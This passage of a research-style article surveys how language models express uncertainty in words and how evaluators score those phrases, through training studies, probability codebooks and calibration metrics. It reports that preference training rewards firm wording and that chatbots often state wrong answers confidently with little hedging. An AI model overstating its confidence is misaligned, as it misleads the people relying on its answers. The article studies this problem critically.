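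Both arguments show that probability isn't the only thing we want from a theory, which most defenders of credences would grant. A buyer can want a car that is fast and cheap even though fast cars cost more, and a scientist can want an informative theory that is also likely to be true. Wesley Salmon pressed a difficulty for Popper's own alternative, corroboration. It summarizes how a theory did in past tests, and Popper denied that it indicates how well the theory will do in future. An engineer choosing between two bridge designs needs to know which is more likely to stand, and a record of past tests doesn't help her if it is no guide to the future.

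The objection therefore applies most strongly to phrases about explanatory theories. If someone calls a theory "probably true", a Popperian will think that a number, a range and a rank order all measure the wrong thing, and will ask instead which tests the theory could have failed. The objection applies much less to claims about particular events, such as "it will probably rain tomorrow" or "the package has probably arrived". Popper himself accepted that events such as coin tosses have probabilities, and people want weather forecasts to be accurate more than they want them to be bold.

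## How models are brought to express confidence in words

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing, from which it picks up phrases such as "probably". Developers then train it on example conversations, and after that on people's preferences between answers. Finally, a user or developer may tell it in a prompt to say when it is unsure. All these steps affect which confidence phrases a model uses, but only some connect the phrases to its chance of being right.

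### What the training text teaches

A person who writes "probably 1932" expresses her own doubt. A model that imitates her learns where people tend to use such phrases, which is different from learning when its own answers are likely to be wrong. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out that OpenAI's early model GPT-3 was better than most people at a computer security quiz but much worse at simple multiplication. If it copied people's confidence, it would be underconfident about security and overconfident about arithmetic.

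Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted confidence phrases and percentages in news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and old books, and found that their frequencies differed widely between these kinds of text. The number 100 was especially common in news, often in quotations from people who were absolutely certain. When they gave exam questions to six commercial models, phrases common in these texts also tended to be common in the answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. They couldn't tell whether the models had trained on those texts, so this is only indirect evidence that models learn how often to use these phrases from their training data.

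The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests and replies. Ulmer and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of four public instruction-tuning datasets and sorted the confidence phrases into strengtheners, such as "certainly", weakeners, such as "might", and neutral or ambiguous phrases. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. However, most of the phrases in every set except Aya were ambiguous, so the imbalance usually involves a minority of the phrases. The counts also don't show whether the strengthened statements were true. If they were, the writers' confidence would be well calibrated, but a model that knew less than the writers would still learn to sound too sure.

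### What preference training rewards

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Kaitlyn Zhou and others found in 2024 that reward models scored plain statements above statements with strengtheners and gave negative scores to statements with weakeners. The chatbots they tested rarely used confidence phrases, and favoured strengtheners when they did. This bias was weaker in models without preference training. In 2025, Leng and others found a similar preference for certainty in a reward model and in a chatbot trained directly on such comparisons.

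The likely reason is that firm answers look more helpful to the people who compare them, especially if they can't easily check the facts. Even a slight preference for firmness could lead a model to overstate its confidence. Suppose the reward were the negative of the Brier penalty, plus a bonus for firm wording. A model with a 70% chance of being right would lose only 0.04 on average by choosing a phrase that stands for 90% over one that stands for 70%, so any bonus above 0.04 would favour the firmer phrase.

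Preference training may affect numbers differently. Tian and others reported in 2023 that the percentages models state became better calibrated after this training, even though the probabilities they assign to their next words became worse calibrated.

Developers' published rules call for more hedging than these reward models favoured. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024 to set out how its models should behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It suggested phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" for a best guess that could well be wrong, and "I don't know" when the model has no leading guess. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence.

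The Brier score gives the same order as OpenAI's ranking if "confident" means 90%, "hedged" means 70% and no answer counts as 50%. The penalties are then 0.01 for a confident right answer, 0.09 for a hedged right answer, 0.25 for no answer, 0.49 for a hedged wrong answer and 0.81 for a confident wrong answer. But a ranking alone doesn't determine how unsure a model should be before it hedges, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it.

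Chatbots in 2025 often did not follow such rules. Ulmer and colleagues cite a test from that March in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

### Early attempts to train models to hedge

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, studied models built for casual conversation. They sorted replies into three levels: admitting ignorance, expressing some doubt and sounding confident. The models' wording was a poor guide to whether their answers were right, but a second model could accurately predict which answers were right. The system as a whole therefore had information that the wording did not convey.

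They used the second model's estimate of how likely the chatbot was to be right to control the wording. The system turned the estimate into a special instruction, and the chatbot had learned to write with the level of confidence that each instruction called for. This greatly improved the match between wording and correctness. Three levels of confidence are too few to distinguish "probably" from "possibly", but using one component to estimate the confidence and another to put it into words lets an evaluator check which of the two caused a badly chosen phrase.

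Lin and colleagues trained a single model, GPT-3, to answer arithmetic questions and follow each answer with the word "Confidence" and a level, either a percentage or one of five words from "lowest" to "highest". They based the training labels on how often GPT-3 was right on each type of question. If it got 44% of a certain kind of subtraction right, they labelled every answer of that kind with either 44% or the middle word, which covered accuracies from 40% to 60%. To score the words, they converted each to the midpoint of its range (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%).

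The labels were crude, since an easy sum received low confidence if it belonged to a hard type of question, but they were based on GPT-3's own record of right and wrong answers rather than on people's phrasing. After training on addition and subtraction, GPT-3 was tested on two new sets of questions. One set covered multiplication and division, and the other had questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208.

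| Brier score on new questions | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence as a percentage | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Confidence as one of five words | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| The same probability every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Words did better than percentages on one set and worse on the other, so the experiment doesn't support a general preference for either. With both formats, GPT-3 was underconfident on the questions with several right answers. Its median accuracy was 65% on those question types, compared with 21% on the types it had trained on, so the confidence levels it had learned were too low.

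Lin and colleagues think GPT-3 was drawing on information it already had about its own uncertainty, because about 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training. They also compared the five words with a simple formula that used only surface features of each question, such as the number of digits. The words clearly beat the formula on multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 0.127 against the formula's 0.177. On questions with several right answers, the scores were much closer, at 0.290 and 0.297, which is weak evidence that GPT-3 had learned anything deeper than which questions look hard.

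In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report replacing the five confidence words with the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", in no meaningful order. The model did very slightly better with the names, so they used the names in their main experiments with words. The training had taught GPT-3 to use five labels for five levels of accuracy, and the ordinary meaning of "high" or "low" didn't help. A score for such labels shows how well the model learned the researchers' code, but not whether a reader who had never seen the code would understand the labels.

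### Asking a model to hedge

Most later researchers have relied on prompts. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers published since 2022 and found that 78% of the methods prompted models to express confidence and 14% trained them on examples. Only 19% worked confidence phrases naturally into the answer, while 61% used numbers, which are easier to extract and score.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested how well models hedge in ordinary sentences, with and without a prompt to do so. To score the answers, they first needed a way to convert hedged sentences into numbers. They took 200 factual questions with their correct answers and asked four chatbots to write each answer at five levels of confidence, from a firm statement to a refusal. They then paid online workers to rate 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100 for how confident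 they sounded, regardless of whether they were true, and collected five ratings per sentence.

The workers disagreed widely, and some ignored the instructions. Tao and colleagues identified a group of reliable workers and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of this group's average for the sentence's level, which left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings. The final test set is the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings, each scored by its average rating. The filter removed careless answers, but it must also have removed sincere ratings by people who understood a phrase in an unusual way, so the agreement in the final set is partly a result of the filter.

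The set also has few firm statements, although models mostly answer firmly unless asked to hedge. Only 64 of its sentences come from the high-confidence level, compared with 988 from the moderate level. One published example states without hedging that two people first met in South Carolina, yet its ratings average about 78, well below the near-certainty that *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* assigns to an unhedged answer.

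Tao and colleagues then trained a small language model, which they call a mapper, to predict the confidence rating of a sentence. They trained it on rated sentences that had not been selected for the test set. Its typical error (root mean squared error) on the test set was about 7 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly to rate the same sentences. The mapper is also far faster and costs almost nothing to run. But it had the advantage of having learned from ratings by the same pool of workers on the same kind of sentence, while GPT-5 had only a short instruction.

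They used the mapper to compare three prompts on ten models. The plain prompt asked for a one-sentence answer and didn't mention confidence. The hedging prompt also told the model to convey any uncertainty by "precisely hedging this answer". The third prompt asked for a score from 0 to 100. The table gives results for five of the models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, hedging | ECE, number | AUROC, plain | AUROC, hedging | AUROC, number |
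|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Under the plain prompt, the wording of several models separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The hedging prompt improved both measures for all ten models, although GPT-5 barely changed. Tao and colleagues conclude that models have some awareness of their uncertainty but express it only when explicitly asked. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 fit this conclusion well. GPT-5's numbers separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its hedges did, so the hedging prompt failed to bring out information that the model could express in numbers.

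Hedges had the lower calibration error in seven of the ten models, while hedges and numbers each had the better AUROC in five. Two scoring choices make hedges harder to compare with numbers. First, the calibration error depends on the mapper. If the mapper scores a firm statement at about 78 where a model asked for a number would write 95, words will look less overconfident on a hard test even if the model's confidence is the same. Second, the AUROC calculation treated a refusal as zero confidence, so a model could improve its score by refusing questions it would have got wrong, without choosing its phrases any better.

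How a model expresses confidence also depends on whom it is told it is addressing. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and gave them roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. The prompt told the models to choose between giving a percentage, using confidence phrases and leaving confidence out. In a neutral setting, most models used only one form or left confidence out. When they addressed a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, and often used words and numbers together. The questions were the same, so much of this extra hedging was probably an imitation of human deference. An evaluator who tests a model in only one setting could easily mistake wording that reflects the role for a sign of the model's confidence.

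### Choosing from a fixed list

Evaluators do not need a mapper if they give the model a list of phrases and assign a number to each in advance. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared such a list with three prompts for numerical confidence, testing four models on 500 questions from each of three sets.

The phrases did worst on average, with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a prompt that asked the model to reason and then state one probability. The other two prompts, which asked for probabilities for several candidate answers, reached 0.75 and 0.77. Calibration error was also highest for the phrases, at 0.25, compared with 0.23, 0.21 and 0.14 for the three numerical prompts in the same order.

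Wang and Zhang take this as a sign that phrases are hard to convert reliably into numbers. That could explain the calibration error, but it can't fully explain the AUROC, which doesn't change as long as the conversion keeps the phrases in order. A short list of phrases also forces many answers to share a confidence level, and these ties can lower AUROC. The fairest comparison is with the prompt that asks for a single probability, and that difference was small. Much of the advantage of the other two prompts may come from making the model consider alternative answers, which it could also do before choosing a phrase.

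Asking each question five times and combining the results greatly improved the phrases, raising their AUROC to 0.79 and cutting their calibration error to 0.15. Numbers still did better, but even the best numerical prompt had an AUROC of only 0.77 when the model answered once. A single "probably" therefore seems to be a noisy signal that varies from one attempt to the next.

### Training models to hedge without being asked

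Users rarely ask a model to hedge, so Tao and colleagues also tried to make Qwen3-8B, a small open model, hedge by default. They had it answer each of 200 SimpleQA questions ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They used this measure to sort the questions into five levels of confidence, then paired each question with sentences that larger chatbots had written to express its level. This produced 8,000 training examples.

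| Qwen3-8B | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | ECE, NQ-Open | AUROC, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Hedging prompt | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Plain prompt after training | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The training improved the model's hedging on both sets of new questions. On SimpleQA, which supplied the training questions, it helped less than adding the hedging instruction to the prompt. On NQ-Open, a separate set of easier questions, it helped more than the instruction on both measures. This suggests the model learned hedging that extends beyond one set of questions, though Tao and colleagues trained only one model.

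Their method has a possible flaw. The chatbots that wrote the training sentences were given the correct answers, but the confidence level came from Qwen3-8B's own attempts. If Qwen3-8B had confidently given a wrong answer ten times, the training would pair high confidence with a correct answer it had never produced. The hedges would then reflect how sure the model was of its own answer, not of the answer in the sentence.

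Reinforcement learning can avoid this by rewarding the model for its own answers. Lin and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a reward based on a proper scoring rule would be more principled than training on labelled examples. It would work for words as well as numbers if a codebook gave each phrase an agreed probability. Under the Brier score, the model's best choice would be the phrase whose probability is closest to its chance of being right. With phrases at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, a model that is 64% likely to be right would do best with the 70% phrase. The model learns whatever meanings the codebook assigns, so if readers take "probably" to mean 60% and the codebook says 75%, successful training will mislead them.

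When Ulmer and colleagues wrote their survey, only a few groups had used reinforcement learning to train models to express confidence. SaySelf rewards agreement between stated confidence and correctness. Other methods use a second model as a listener, and one of these trains on the forecasts that readers make from the text. More recently, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a different goal, matching a model's wording to its own uncertainty. MetaFaith had earlier pursued this goal through prompts.

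A system can also add the hedge after the model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* gives a language model the finished answer and a list of phrases that suit the desired confidence level, and tells it to rewrite the answer without changing its meaning. This requires no retraining of the model that answered, and the confidence estimate can come from any source. As in Mielke and colleagues' system, the word "probably" depends on a separate estimate, and the model that answered may not have written it.

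## Translating each phrase into one number

The simplest way to score a confidence phrase is to replace it with the probability listed for it in a table and apply the usual formulas. If the table lists "probably" at 70%, then "Probably 1932" gets the same Brier penalty as "1932, and I am 70% confident". This assumes that each phrase stands for one probability and that the table has the right one. Evaluators take their tables from surveys, official codebooks or the speaker's own track record, and these sources differ enough to change which of two speakers scores better.

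### Surveys and codebooks

In a typical survey, people read a phrase and say what percentage it suggests to them. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, tabulated the average answers from 20 studies, covering 52 expressions. Most of the respondents were students, physicians, other medical workers or science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though the questions and instructions differed. Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages might be good enough to build a codebook on. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

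On average, respondents put even absolute words below 100%, with "always" at 98% and "certain" at 95%. This matters most for the logarithmic score, which gives a wrong answer marked "certain" a penalty of 3.0 if the evaluator takes the word to mean 95%, but an infinite penalty if the evaluator takes it to mean 100%.

Mosteller and Youtz also found an approximate rule for modified phrases. Adding "very", or a negative prefix such as "un-", halves the distance to the relevant end of the scale. Suppose "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points short of 100%. "Very likely" is then 15 points short, at 85%. "Unlikely" is 15 points from the other end, at 15%, and "very unlikely" is at 7.5%. This puts "unlikely" farther from 50% than "likely", whose mirror image would be 30%. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz likewise found that positive phrases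 were closer to 50% than the matching negative ones, except for phrases with the word "chance". They asked people for the numbers that suited each phrase and the phrases that suited each multiple of 5%, and the two sets of answers were highly consistent.

Official codebooks usually give each phrase a range of probabilities. US intelligence agencies follow *ICD 203*, a directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) last revised in 2015. Its scale has seven steps, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), and treats "probable" as a synonym of "likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale. An evaluator who needs a single number usually takes the midpoint of the range.

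| Phrase | US intelligence range | Midpoint | IPCC range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 87.5% | 90–100% | 95% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 67.5% | 66–100% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 32.5% | 0–33% | 16.5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 12.5% | 0–10% | 5% |

The midpoints for "likely" are more than 15 points apart, partly because the IPCC's range extends to 100% and so includes "very likely". An IPCC author who was 95% sure would normally write "very likely", so the IPCC midpoint is probably higher than the probability its authors mean by "likely".

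Both scales are also symmetrical or nearly so, while ordinary usage is not. If the halving rule is right and "likely" means about 70%, most people take "unlikely" to mean about 15%, which is below the US range for the word. A speaker who used "unlikely" in the ordinary way, for things that happen 15% of the time, would look badly calibrated if the word were scored as 32.5%, the midpoint of that range.

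Scoring each phrase at the midpoint of its range can even reward an analyst for breaking the codebook. Suppose she is 79% confident. On the US scale, she should write "likely", which covers 55–80%. Replacing her credence with a midpoint worsens her expected Brier score by the square of the difference between them. That penalty is 0.013 for "likely", at 67.5%, and 0.007 for "very likely", at 87.5%, so she expects to score better by writing "very likely".

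Committees write most codebooks, and the ranges they choose can be a poor match for how people understand the words. For climate science, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, instead worked out the ranges that gave the most agreement between the people communicating, and found the resulting table more effective than the IPCC's. Meanings may also change over time, so Wark, whose survey had replies from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, proposed fixing a range for each word and updating it as the meaning changed. Such changes seem to be slow, since the studies that Mosteller and Youtz reviewed show stable meanings over 20 years.

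### How the choice of number changes the ranking

Suppose a speaker says "probably" about ten claims, and seven of them are true. If the evaluator replaces the word with a probability q, the average Brier score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

A rival judges the same ten claims and says "65%" each time. Her score is 0.2125, with no translation needed. Whether she wins depends on the number the evaluator assigns to "probably".

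| "Probably" read as | Speaker's Brier score | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2200 | Rival |
| 67.5%, the midpoint for "probable" on the US scale | 0.2106 | Speaker |
| 70% | 0.2100 | Speaker |
| 75%, the figure for "probable" on Kent's chart | 0.2125 | Tie |
| 90% | 0.2500 | Rival |

The speaker wins only if "probably" is translated as a number between 65% and 75%, although her judgment is the same in every row. More data would not help, because the scores would be the same if she said "probably" 10,000 times and was right 7,000 times.

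An evaluator can take the number for each phrase from the speaker's own record, but this makes calibration automatic. She was right 70% of the time when she said "probably", so the evaluator reads the word as 70% and gives her the best score available, 0.21. A speaker who was right on only 40% of the claims she called "almost certain" would also come out as perfectly calibrated, because the phrase would be translated as 40%, although anyone who took her at her word would be badly misled. If the fit is exact, the calibration part of the Brier score is zero, leaving only the discrimination part. An evaluator can therefore use a fitted table to tell whether a speaker's phrases separate right answers from wrong ones, but not whether she chose phrases that other people would understand. Fitting the table on one set of questions and scoring on another leaves some calibration error, which measures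 how stable the speaker's habits are.

The table also affects whether the score rewards honesty. A speaker who doesn't know the table can't tell which phrase has the number closest to her credence, so her score depends partly on whether she happens to mean the same thing by each phrase as the evaluator does.

### An early comparison of words and numbers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried both a survey table and a fitted table on five chatbots that newer models have since replaced. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which are designed to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. In some prompts they asked for a probability, and in another they asked the model to choose from a list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance".

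They first translated the phrases using the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, a survey of 123 people on social media. The middle half of the answers ran from 65% to 75% for "likely" and from 60% to 75% for "probable". They then translated each phrase a second way, as the share of answers with that phrase that were correct on a separate set of questions. Phrases that the model rarely used kept their survey values. The table shows the expected calibration error for GPT-4, the strongest of the five models at the time.

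| GPT-4, expected calibration error | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Number, after listing four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, survey table | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Phrase, fitted table | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Tian and colleagues concluded that models can express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words. This holds on TriviaQA, but on the other two question sets it depends on which table is used to convert phrases to numbers. On both sets, phrases did worse than the four-guess numbers with survey values but better with fitted values. On TruthfulQA, this reversal occurred for all five chatbots.

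The fitted table had an advantage over the raw numbers because it used the right answers to other questions. Tian and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving every method a one-parameter correction, like the one Guo and colleagues had used for neural networks. On SciQ, phrases with survey values had done clearly worse before the correction, but GPT-4's error with them then fell to 0.024, the lowest of the three. The error was 0.052 for phrases with fitted values and 0.059 for the four-guess numbers.

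Discrimination, or how well GPT-4 could tell its good answers from its bad ones, hardly changed. Tian and colleagues measured it by how accuracy rises as the evaluator discards the least confident answers, on a scale where 1 is best. On SciQ, GPT-4's phrases scored 0.835 with the survey table and 0.828 with the fitted one, and its one-guess numbers scored 0.843. The large differences in calibration error therefore came mostly from the conversion into probabilities, and much less from discrimination.

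### How models read the phrases

Evaluators often have a second language model translate the phrases into numbers, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* does, but they could also ask a model what its own words mean. Both approaches require the model to read the phrases roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times what percentage each expression represents, and compared the averages with the human figures in Mosteller and Youtz.

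Averaged over all the models, the expressions were in the same order as for people, and "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" had almost the same values. Most of the others were somewhat higher than for people. "Possible" differed most, at about 51% compared with 37% for people. The human average is an unreliable benchmark for this word because people split between readings near zero and readings near 50%, so 37% may describe few of them.

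Models also treat opposites more symmetrically than people do. People's figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 85%, as the halving rule predicts, while the models' figures add up to about 96%. The models' figures are biased upward for both positive and negative words. Petridis and colleagues emphasize the bias on negative words such as "unlikely" in their abstract, but the extra shift on those words averaged only 2.1 points and was borderline statistically significant, and they call it suggestive.

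Asking for an explanation along with the number made most models more consistent across attempts, but didn't bring their numbers closer to people's. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90% chance. In several attempts, gpt-oss-20b estimated how likely someone was to type the prompt instead of interpreting the phrase, and so put "almost certain" at 1%.

Petridis and colleagues also tested how closely a model could recover a number from its own description of it. For each of 30 random numbers from 0 to 100, they asked the model for a word or short phrase to describe the number, then asked in a separate query what number that phrase represents. They did this five times for each number. A model that always answers 50 is off by 25 points on average, so a useful vocabulary has to do better than that. A model that answers with only k different values is off by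 at least 25/k points on average, which is 1.7 points for the 15 values that GPT-5.5 used.

| Model | Average round-trip error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 |

The last four, all small models, did worse than a constant answer of 50. Petridis and colleagues shuffled each model's answers to estimate chance performance, and only Mistral-7B was indistinguishable from it, though Llama3-8B was borderline. The other two preserved some information about the starting number, but their errors were too large for the answers to be useful. A low error shows only that a model's two mappings agree with each other. A model using a private code, like the names "john" and "sam" that Lin and colleagues taught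 GPT-3, could get a perfect score.

A study by Kejriwal and colleagues in *npj Complexity*, which compared how people and models read such phrases, had less favourable results. In *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, Kejriwal (2026) reports that people and models agreed at the extremes but differed widely on hedges such as "maybe". The models' readings also shifted when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English. Ballon, in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article from Kejriwal's institute, reports that the differences between people and models were statistically significant for 13 of the 17 phrases. People took "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4's reading was often closer to four-fifths. On several phrases, GPT-3.5 was closer to people than the newer GPT-4.

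The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both found that models and people agree closely on the most extreme phrases, and that models give higher numbers for the phrases in between. With enough answers, a statistical test can detect small differences, so 13 of 17 differences can be significant even if the models' curve follows the human one closely. The *npj Complexity* study also used older models and placed the phrases in dozens of scenarios, while Petridis and colleagues presented them alone. But the gap on "likely" is large enough to affect scores. If 65% of a speaker's "likely" claims are true, reading the word as 80% adds 0.15², or about 0.02, to the Brier score. In the example of the two speakers, a difference of 0.0025 decided the winner.

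### When the translator has its own opinion

Scoring requires a translator to estimate how confident the speaker sounds, regardless of whether the speaker is right. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can judge a speaker's confidence separately from the truth of the statement. The researchers first used statements that nobody could check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", with 14 different expressions in the place of "likely". They asked 94 people and ten models how probable the speaker thought each statement was. Seven of the models matched the most common human answers better than the average person did.

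Belem and colleagues then switched to statements that a model could check against its own knowledge, half of them true and half false. The phrase still expresses only what the speaker thinks, so its number should not depend on whether the statement is true. But the six best models gave the same phrases numbers that were 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. In a further test with 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models also gave lower numbers when the statement was false, by about 6 to 17 points. The researchers used the truth of a statement as a stand-in for the model's belief about it, and they checked that belief separately.

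The effect also appears when models write text instead of numbers. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". The headline about human-caused climate change presented it as the scientists' conclusion, while the one about vaccines and autism mentioned only a "possible link". Many readers would prefer these headlines to more literal ones, but an evaluator using them to judge how confident each passage sounded would get the wrong answer.

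This bias could seriously distort an evaluation, because a translator that recognises right answers can add discrimination that the speaker never showed. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 50 right, and writes "possibly" every time. A fixed table gives every "possibly" the same number, so the AUROC is correctly 0.5. If the translator instead reads "possibly" as 60% on the right answers and 53% on the wrong ones, the AUROC rises to 1. A gap of one percentage point would have the same effect.

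A fixed table avoids the problem because it uses only the phrase. An evaluator may still need a model to read whole sentences, for example when the hedges are spread over several clauses. She could then replace the factual claim with one that nobody can check, and ask the model for the number afterward. She could also measure the bias by attaching the same phrases to true and false claims, as Belem and colleagues did.

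### Defining a word and using it

All these experiments measure the number a model gives when asked what a phrase means, not how often the model is right when it uses the phrase in its own answers. A model could agree closely with other models that "likely" means 80% and still write "likely" in answers that are right only half the time.

Two warnings about miscommunication assume that models use probability words as they define them. Kejriwal warns that a model might use "likely" to represent an 80% probability while a human reader assumes 65%. Petridis and colleagues warn that when a model calls a side effect "unlikely", patients will underestimate the risk that the model has in mind. The number-to-word step of the round trip is closer to actual use, but there the prompt supplies the probability. When a model answers a question about side effects, it has to estimate the probability itself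 before choosing a phrase, and the phrase may not match that estimate closely.

A model's own definitions are a poor basis for judging whether its hedges mislead people. If a model defines "unlikely" as 25%, and the events it calls unlikely happen 25% of the time, it will look well calibrated by its own definitions. But readers who take the word to mean 15% will expect too few of those events. A survey of the intended readers is a better basis, although their answers may vary too much for one number to represent them.

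An evaluator can remove much of the guesswork by putting the codebook in the prompt, telling the model in advance that "likely" will count as 70%. If only half of its "likely" answers are then right, the model either was overconfident or didn't follow the codebook. This doesn't work for answers that already exist, or for testing how a model hedges without a codebook. In those cases, the evaluator can repeat the calculation with several plausible codebooks. If one model scores better than another whether "probably" counts as 60%, 70% or 80%, the choice of codebook doesn't explain its lead.

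## Treating a phrase as a spread of probabilities

People read some phrases so differently that no single number represents them well. In a survey of 142 radiologists, 17.6% took "possibly" to mean a probability of 10–25%, 16.9% took it to mean 25–75%, and a few chose figures below 5% or above 75%. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) therefore replace the single number with a distribution, a curve that shows how much weight each probability from 0 to 1 receives. Unlike a credal set, a distribution shows which probabilities are more typical. Tao and colleagues scored each hedged sentence by its average rating, but they call this suboptimal for the same reason and suggest using distributions instead.

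### From survey answers to a calibration curve

Wang and colleagues describe each phrase with a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Its height at a probability s is proportional to s^(α−1) × (1 − s)^(β−1), and its mean is α / (α + β). For a given mean, a larger sum α + β makes the curve narrower. For example, they give Beta(2,2) for "maybe", which is a broad hump centred on 50%, and Beta(4,1) for "likely", which has a mean of 80% and is highest at 100%.

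The beta curve fitted to a set of survey answers has the same mean, m, and variance, v, as the answers. This gives α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1, and α is m times that sum. Suppose the answers for "maybe" average 50% and have a standard deviation of about 22 points, which is a variance of 0.05. Then α + β = 0.25/0.05 − 1 = 4, and the curve is Beta(2,2).

A language model can supply the curves instead. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick rated sentences with different hedges, and its ratings rose with the strength of the hedge. This is evidence that the model ranks the phrases correctly, but not that its curves would be as wide as the range of people's interpretations.

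The next step is to sort the answers into bins. An answer with a stated confidence of 70% goes into one bin, but an answer marked "maybe" goes partly into every bin, in proportion to the area under its curve in that bin. With five bins, one answer divides as follows.

| Bin | "Maybe", Beta(2,2) | "Likely", Beta(4,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.104 | 0.002 |
| 20–40% | 0.248 | 0.024 |
| 40–60% | 0.296 | 0.104 |
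| 60–80% | 0.248 | 0.280 |
| 80–100% | 0.104 | 0.590 |

Suppose a model marks 50 answers "maybe", of which 25 are right, and another 50 "likely", of which 40 are right. The top bin then holds the equivalent of 5.2 "maybe" answers and 29.5 "likely" answers. Of these 34.7 answers, 26.2 (2.6 + 23.6) are right, or 76%. The bottom bin consists almost entirely of "maybe" answers, so about 50% of its answers are right.

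Wang and colleagues use 100 bins. As the bins get narrower, the shares of right answers form a smooth curve r(s), and the expected calibration error becomes

ECE = ∫ |r(s) − s| f(s) ds

where f(s) is the average height at s of the curves for all the answers. To find r(s), the evaluator computes the share of right answers, giving each answer a weight equal to the height of its phrase's curve at s. If every curve shrinks to a single point, the method gives the ordinary ECE. One practical advantage is that the calibration curve changes little with the number of bins, whereas the usual version can change a lot.

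### Why a vague phrase looks miscalibrated

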